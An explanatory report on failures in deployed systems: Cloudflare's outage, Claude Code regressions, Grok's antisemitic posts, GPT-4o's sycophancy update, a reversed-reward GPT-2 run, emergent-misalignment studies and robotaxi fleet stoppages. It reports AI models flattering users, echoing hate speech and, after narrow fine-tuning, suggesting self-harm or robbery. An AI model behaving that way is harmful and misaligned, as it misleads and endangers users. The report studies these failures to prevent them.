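The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Each word in a system prompt can shift the scores of every token the model produces, and small shifts add up over long tasks. Suppose a programming assistant has to get thirty steps right in a row and succeeds at each step 99% of the time, so it completes 74% of its tasks. If a new instruction lowers the success rate per step to 98%, someone checking individual steps would barely notice, but users would see the share of completed tasks fall to 55%.

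In ordinary code, an engineer can search for every place that uses a variable before changing it. Nobody can trace the effects of a sentence in a prompt this way, because they depend on billions of weights and on the sentences around it. Engineers have to run the model and see what happens. To find a harmful line afterwards, they use *ablation*, which means removing lines one at a time and testing again.

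### An oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for other companies' websites and protects them from attack. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, meaning a program rather than a person, so that website owners can block likely bots. The model relies on a file that lists its *features*, the traits of a request that it uses to calculate the score. Because bots change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare generated a new feature file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

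Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the feature file listed the columns of a certain table without specifying a database. This had made no difference while the query had access to only one database. The change gave it access to a second, which held the underlying tables, so it listed columns from both. The file normally had about 60 features, and the software that read it had reserved memory for 200. The duplicates took the file over that limit. The software had no way to handle the error, so it crashed, and visitors to many websites got an error page.

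The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services from outside, saw a significant share of the services that depend on Cloudflare fail within minutes.

Finding the cause took much longer. Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, so at first only part of the database cluster produced bad files. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, went down at the same time by coincidence. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was responsible, and by 14:30 they had replaced it. The last services recovered at 17:06. The gradual release had not contained the damage, because the file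 built from the changed database still went to the whole network at once.

The outage also caused errors without a crash. Cloudflare was moving customers from an older version of its proxy, the program that handles web requests, to a newer one. The newer version crashed on the file, while the older one accepted it but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people, while those that did not use it were unaffected. Cloudflare considered this the lesser harm, and during the outage its engineers switched two internal services to the older version. That was sensible for services that didn't need the score, but for a shop whose customers could not get in, a wrong score was about as bad as a crash and harder to explain.

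### Three changes to Claude Code

A silent fault can last for weeks. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the decline to three changes to the product built around the model. The serving software, which caused the 2025 bugs, was working normally, and customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

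| Change | Active in 2026 | Models affected | Checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Internal evaluations, which found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits |
| Cache bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification, use by staff |
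| Limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Several weeks of internal testing, with no decline on the chosen evaluations |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. It announced the change in the program and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic had correctly predicted a small loss of quality from its evaluations, but it mistakenly assumed that users would accept the loss in return for speed. It reversed the decision when enough of them objected.

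The cache bug was a programming error. While Claude works on a task, the conversation history normally includes its earlier reasoning, so it can see why it made a particular edit. Anthropic also caches recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper and faster to process. After a period of inactivity, the conversation drops out of the cache, and the system has to process the whole history again. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning a single time whenever a user came back after more than an hour.

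Instead, the program deleted Claude's older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning for the current step. Claude kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do. The deletions also stopped requests from matching the cache, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

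The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, which found the bug when it ran on the newer Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code, but missed it when it ran on Opus 4.6.

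The length limit was a short addition to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic instructed it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the limit had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it in the next release. A drop of this size is easy to miss because scores also vary by chance. If a model gets 70% of questions right, its scores on two separate sets of 500 questions will typically differ by about three percentage points.

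The three changes together looked like random variation because they affected different people at different times. A user who always worked in short sessions would have noticed only the lower effort, while one who had set the effort back to high but took long breaks would have noticed only the forgetfulness. According to Anthropic's dates, the effort change and the cache bug overlapped for twelve days, and none of the three was active from 10 to 16 April, so quality should have recovered before dropping again. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual ones, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problem.

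InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted to editing code without studying it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings fit both the lower effort and the lost reasoning. Anthropic's evaluations did show the loss from the effort change, although InfoQ says that the company's internal checks caught none of the three problems.

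It is hard to say how much worse Claude Code became overall. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in code quality. Without knowing the team's method, readers can't compare this figure with the 3% drop that Anthropic found for one change on one evaluation. The article also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. Those tests don't measure the effect of the three changes.

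Many users suspected that Anthropic had degraded its models to save scarce computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it denies degrading its models on purpose. It has since promised to test every change to the system prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

### Old instructions in Grok's prompt

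The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed much faster and more visibly. It answers users publicly on the social network X, and on 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that fed into Grok, and the update unexpectedly added outdated instructions. xAI noticed Grok's replies the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. Engineers used ablations to identify three instructions as responsible: to be blunt and not worry about offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

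None of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. Matching the tone of a post is harmless when the post is friendly, but in a thread full of hate speech, the instruction to do so led Grok to write more of it. According to xAI, the instructions sometimes caused Grok to ignore its core values in order to give an engaging answer. The harm came from combining the instructions with what users had already written, so a test on neutral questions would have missed it.

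Not everyone accepted xAI's account. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that over the 4 July weekend the company had changed Grok's published instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the explanation flimsy and blames Musk's efforts to give Grok his own political views. The timing supports xAI's account, because the worst posts came hours after the code update but several days after the published change. However, xAI ran the ablations itself, and both explanations could be true, since Musk may well have wanted Grok to be more provocative but not to behave as it did.

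There is better evidence that prompts alone can change Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's report on an analysis by *The New York Times*, Grok reversed its position on the number of genders between 8 and 11 July, after a further change to its instructions. A version sold to businesses, which did not have those instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same political questions.

### A reward that favoured flattery

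Changing a model's training is slower than changing its prompt, but the new weights also reach everyone at once. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals have different weights and cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together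 they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A toy example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total rewards are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w.

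The honest answer scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. A change that raises *w* from 0 to 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead, 0.74 to 0.66, and another change of the same size would also be safe by itself. Together, the two changes raise *w* to 0.4. The flattering answer then scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favor flattery.

The update passed OpenAI's usual checks. Tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares them with the rest, people seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it appeared, because one of the test's measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the new reward signal had already trained the model to get good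 feedback of that kind.

OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. The company had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update that had scored well and that users liked. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

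The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It now says it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements look good.

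### The reversed reward sign

OpenAI had seen a much cruder reward fault six years earlier. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes experiments in which its researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a cheerful way. Paid workers compared continuations, a separate model learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions served as the reward. To keep the text natural, the researchers also subtracted a penalty, the *KL penalty*, when the model moved too far from its original way of writing. The ideal result of such training is

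π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r / β).

Here ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model continues story *x* with text *y*, π(y|x) is the probability after training, *r* is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5, two continuations that were equally likely before training and have rewards of 1 and −1 end up with probabilities of 98% and 2%.

While reorganising the code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, because the penalty for unnatural text would have become a bonus. The same bug also reversed the penalty's own sign, so the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty and only *r* changed sign. In the example, the worse continuation would now have a 98% probability, and its English would be just as good.

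The workers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model therefore learned to write nothing else, however innocent the beginning of the story. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. People were rating the model's output during the run but had no way to stop the training. The paper suggests giving them the equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line halt production.

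### When narrow bad data causes broad misbehaviour

Bad training data can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the data does not cover. Companies often *fine-tune* a finished model, or train it further on a small set of examples for a particular job. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security weakness. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a quick way to make money. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*, and fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it.

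GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The headline figure was 20%, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that this came from eight questions selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The 6% rate is the fairer estimate, and it is still far too high for a model fine-tuned only on bad code.

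Few companies would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but many training sets contain wrong answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with incorrect advice on subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. In every subject, the bad advice made GPT-4o misbehave more broadly. After training on wrong advice about cars, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtly wrong answers made the model misbehave slightly more than absurd ones did, and they are also harder to filter out.

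A few errors did not have this effect. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, they saw mild misalignment with 25% bad data for health advice but only with 75% for code. Most of their data was synthetic, written by a model they had told to be wrong. Answers written by people had weaker effects, and in some tests caused misalignment only if the model also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used real answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most down-voted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most up-voted ones, to a lesser extent, so poor data quality can't be the whole explanation.

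The effect also varies greatly between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among twelve open models it appeared consistently in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues warn that the reported rates depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. They tested eight models after fine-tuning on thirteen datasets and found that two models with the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

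*Reward models*, which rate other models' answers during training, may be more vulnerable to bad data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models fine-tuned on 1,000 flawed comparisons from medicine or finance changed more than language models trained on the same examples. A damaged reward model could pass its faults on to every model trained with it, much as the reversed sign did.

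Researchers still dispute why narrow data has such broad effects. Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that bad examples strengthen the unpleasant ones. Inside GPT-4o they found a pattern of activity, which they call a "toxic persona", that is most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The pattern's activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while ordinary tests still found no misalignment, so it could serve as an early warning. However, the researchers found the pattern by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and a company facing an unfamiliar fault would not know which of millions of patterns to watch.

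### How abruptly the change appears

Researchers disagree on whether the misbehaviour appears suddenly during training. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition in 2025, and Schreiber and Goldstein found something similar in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1. For the first 8 of 40 training steps, or about 1,000 examples, the model trained on insecure code was no more misaligned than one trained on secure code. By step 8 the insecure-code model had already learned 93% of the intended skill, and after that its behaviour deteriorated sharply.

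Other studies found a smoother or less reliable pattern. In most of the runs by Zhang and colleagues, misalignment grew steadily as the training loss fell. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment in a smaller model, but not the clear transition. They saw one sudden turn in the weights, around step 200, but it did not recur in later phases of training, and such turns did not consistently match changes in behaviour. A model also seemed to recover after only 40 good examples, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. This is a reason to be cautious about the result of Wang and colleagues, who restored GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code.

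Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the change. Many studies score each answer from 0 to 100 and count it as misaligned if it scores below 30. Suppose the average score falls by 10 points from each test to the next, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points around that average.

| Average score | Answers counted as misaligned |
|---|---|
| 70 | 0.003% |
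| 60 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 40 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |

The model gets worse at a constant rate, but the misalignment rate stays near zero and then shoots up. An engineer who plotted the average score would have seen the decline much earlier. The choice of metric can't explain every sudden change, because Schreiber and Goldstein used average scores and still saw a sharp fall in DeepSeek-V3.1.

They recommend saving copies of the model throughout training and keeping the last one that shows no misalignment. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, this copy retained at least 90% of the intended skill. The method works only if somebody tests each copy on questions unrelated to the job, such as what it would do to a friend who betrayed it. A team training a model to write code has little reason to ask such questions.

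## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark, and robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at them. Many cars needed help at once, and Waymo's staff could not respond to them all promptly. On 31 March 2026, at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. According to press reports that no authority has confirmed, the cars had lost contact with a remote service on which they all depended.

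### Why stopping is safe for one car but not for a hundred

Both companies run Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves within a limited area without relying on anyone on board to take over. When such a car can't continue, it has to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a safe state that is often just a stop. It may also contact *remote assistance*, a team of people who advise the software from elsewhere. This works well when only one car stops. Other drivers steer around it, a remote worker responds, and the car moves off or a crew collects it.

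All of this assumes that few cars stop at once. When a hundred stop, they block the lanes other drivers would use to get past, the remote workers are busy, and there aren't enough crews. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

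Treating the stops as independent badly understates the danger. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and each spends one minute in a thousand stopped in a traffic lane. On average, less than one car is stopped at any moment, and the chance that ten or more are stopped at once is roughly one in 70 million. That figure no longer holds when a single power cut or lost connection stops many cars together. The fleet can then block the city even if every car follows its safety rule correctly.

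### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

The blackout cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes, though, the software asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and the checks had worked well in smaller outages.

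The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours Waymo's cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some cars back to their depots, but only because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking or recalling the remaining cars.

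During the eleven hours, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 retrievals. Its summary of a city hearing on the blackout refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars. By Waymo's figures, each car in the area stopped about twice on average.

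Waymo warns that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion and other people's erratic driving. It also argues that someone would have to review each stop by hand to tell whether the car needed help. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many cars were stuck at dark signals. It also doesn't show how long each stop lasted beyond the first two minutes, which matters more when an ambulance is behind the car.

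*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

The fire department identified three cases in which Waymo cars hindered its crews:

- Shortly after 2:20 p.m., firefighters at the substation fire that had caused the blackout had to move a Waymo out of the way of other fire engines.
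- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A crew on its way to a burning building found Grant Avenue completely blocked. The city had sent companies a message to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m., and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day. Eventually, the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

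The city cautions that its staff kept these records to run emergency services, not to evaluate robotaxis, and that the effects of the cars are often hard to separate from those of the blackout. Most of the extra emergency calls were unrelated to Waymo. The city also believes its figures miss many incidents, because drivers and dispatchers had more urgent work than filling in reports.

Waymo apologised at the hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests for remote assistance had also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews needed to report blocked roads. The company declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it has for each remote worker.

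Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right for the delays after 5 p.m., since the cars did what their designers intended and the company had not arranged enough help. His explanation doesn't account for the car that blocked firefighters at the substation more than two hours before the surge.

### Whether the growing queue gave a warning

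The cause of the delays is simple arithmetic. Suppose requests arrive at a rate of *a* per minute and the staff can clear *c* per minute. While *a* is below *c*, queues form by chance and disappear again. Once *a* exceeds *c*, the backlog after *t* minutes is

B = (a − c) · t,

and a car that joins the queue waits about B/c minutes for its turn.

Waymo has not published its request rates or staffing, so these numbers are invented. Suppose thirty remote workers each take two minutes to handle a request, which gives *c* = 15 requests per minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive per minute. If a small outage raises the rate to 14, the staff are busier but still keep up. If a larger outage raises it to 18, the backlog grows by three requests every minute.

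| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 1 minute |
| 10 | 30 | 2 minutes |
| 30 | 90 | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 165 | 11 minutes |

A 40% rise in requests does almost no harm, but an 80% rise makes the wait keep growing for as long as the rise lasts. This may be why the confirmation checks caused no trouble in smaller outages. Their success showed only that *a* had stayed below *c*, not how close the two had come.

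The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fall back to 10 a minute after 55 minutes, the queue shrinks by five a minute and takes the staff another 33 minutes to clear. In San Francisco, most incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

A real fleet differs from the formula in two ways. A car already waiting for help sends no new requests, which slows the growth of the queue. But it may also block other robotaxis, which then need help too, much as an overloaded computer network can generate extra traffic that keeps it overloaded.

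In principle, the queue could have served as a warning. In the example, an operator who compares arrivals with capacity can see the problem as soon as the rate passes 15 requests a minute, while one who waits for two-minute delays notices it ten minutes later. If the rate climbs slowly, there may be hours of warning. Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so it evidently considers this measurement useful.

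It is less clear how much warning there was on 20 December. If requests rose steadily from noon, an operator could have seen them approaching the limit all afternoon, but if they jumped at 5 p.m., there was little time to act. The ambulance crew's first call to Waymo came only 28 minutes later, and a company can't clear hundreds of cars from the streets in a few minutes. Waymo says the cars had no notable issues until the surge, which fits a jump slightly better, but it has not published the request counts that would settle the question.

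An alert also helps little unless the operator can quickly reduce *a* or increase *c*. Waymo can now tell its cars that a region is blacked out, so they have the reason the signals are dark and send fewer requests. This is probably more valuable than the alert, because it acts on the whole fleet at once and needs no extra staff.

An earlier warning came on 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency centre was active, when dispatchers made five calls to the same hotline and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Measuring the queue on the day of the failure could not have replaced fixing the hotline in the six months after the June incident.

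More staff would help, and some cities require a minimum number. According to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), rules in force in Shanghai since 30 October 2026 require companies testing or demonstrating driverless cars to have one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval. At one for every three, 829 cars would need 277 officers. If every car requested help at once and each request took two minutes, the officers would finish in six minutes, whereas the thirty workers in the example would need 56. But a company that pays one officer for every three cars loses much of what it saves by having no drivers.

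The same rules require someone to be on the way to an immobilised car within 15 minutes. A company can easily do this for one car, but for a hundred cars spread across a city it would need many more crews than it uses on an ordinary day.

San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to test those plans with city agencies. An earthquake is the obvious concern, because it could knock out traffic signals and the mobile network while increasing the need for ambulances. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can cope with an earthquake.

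### The Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026

Wuhan is one of the main cities for Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. At 8:57 p.m., police began receiving reports of cars blocking the road, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 robotaxis were affected, Reuters reported in The Express Tribune (2026). Police said nobody was injured, although videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stationary cars.

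One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road when his car stopped. In Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Lu says the app kept showing the trip as active while customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

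Other passengers' experiences with the help system varied widely. One got through on the emergency button within seconds, was told that staff were coming, and left the car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another said the emergency button repeatedly cut off the call and it took more than 20 attempts to reach the official hotline, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). An overloaded call centre could explain the dropped calls, but their cause is not public.

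Customer service also seems to have known little about the scale of the failure. A representative told reporters that the company could look into the matter only if they gave a vehicle number, and claimed not to know of any widespread malfunction, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Support staff who look into one vehicle at a time can easily miss that a hundred complaints share a cause.

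The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure" and said the cause was still under investigation. That term would cover a fault in the cars' software, in Baidu's servers or in the connection between them.

In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026) went further and stated that the cars stopped where they were because losing communication with the cloud platform had triggered their minimal-risk strategy. It gave no source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University whom Wang interviewed, also thought a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at once.

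This explanation is plausible because it fits the message about a network issue and the way the cars stopped in their lanes. The simultaneous timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a faulty update or a bad map file could also stop many cars at once. One passenger told reporters that the car had been jerky from the start of the trip, which could mean a deteriorating connection or a fault in the car itself.

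An official at Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that the authorities had begun an investigation and would publish the results. By 5 September, according to FintecDaily, Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause, the details of its repairs or any changes to the system. CrowdStrike, by contrast, published a first review within days of its 2024 outage and a full technical analysis within weeks. Without a similar account from Baidu, outsiders cannot judge whether operators in Wuhan had any warning, such as slower responses from the servers, or whether other companies' fleets have the same weakness.

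If the reported mechanism is correct, the Wuhan failure may have given less warning than the one in San Francisco. A queue takes time to build up and the company can measure it, but a lost connection can affect every car within seconds, and the first sign may be the stoppage itself. Extra remote workers would not have helped in Wuhan, because they could not have connected to the cars.

In both cities, the place where the cars stopped made matters worse. Zhu said the affected cars should ideally have pulled over instead of stopping in active traffic lanes. Industry analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suspected that the designers of the "safe stop" had not adequately considered how a large-scale failure would affect traffic.

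### The permit freeze and a rule on local control

After the stoppage, Chinese authorities suspended new robotaxi licences in late April and barred companies from adding driverless vehicles to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) adds that local governments had to tighten their safety reviews. The freeze also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. Including them was reasonable if their cars depended on remote services in a similar way to Baidu's, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they did.

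AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities were issuing permits again by July. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan at the beginning of August, about four months after the stoppage, but only in three outer districts with simpler traffic. FintecDaily reports that users in one district completed trips normally, while others in Caidian waited a long time and no car accepted their order.

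Meanwhile, China was finishing its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 vehicles, in which a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4 vehicles. A draft completed in June addressed the mechanism that the press had reported in Wuhan. Under the draft, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the system must carry out a reasonable control strategy using what is on board and must not leave the problem to remote staff. Global China EV describes a related provision that bars a Level 4 system from relying on remote assistance to perform the driving task.

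The authorities approved the final standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). It specifies when a car must begin its minimal-risk strategy and how to carry it out, and TechNode notes that it also covers remote assistance. The industry ministry began work on the standard in 2025, so the Wuhan failure did not prompt it, though the failure showed an obvious use for its rule on local control.

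How much the rule would help depends on what counts as a reasonable strategy. A car that loses its connection and drives on to a lay-by would clearly meet the aim of the draft. A car that stops in its lane also acts without remote help, and on an elevated road with no shoulder it may have no better option. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars still had their connection and could cross dark traffic signals unaided, but they sometimes waited for a confirmation that came late. A rule for failed remote assistance would cover this only if a long delay counts as a failure.

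### Waymo's construction-zone failures

A fault shared by Waymo's whole fleet also caused problems on freeways in 2026, but in a series of separate incidents. On 11 April, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them, according to the report it filed with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

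On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided on a recall.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. The fault took effect only when a car met a certain kind of roadworks, so unlike the lost connection reported in Wuhan, it could not stop every car at once. Waymo therefore had more than a dozen incidents to learn from before the recall. It repaired the cars by sending them new software, starting on 16 June. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

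The repair did not prevent further incidents. In the autumn, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the lanes behind them.

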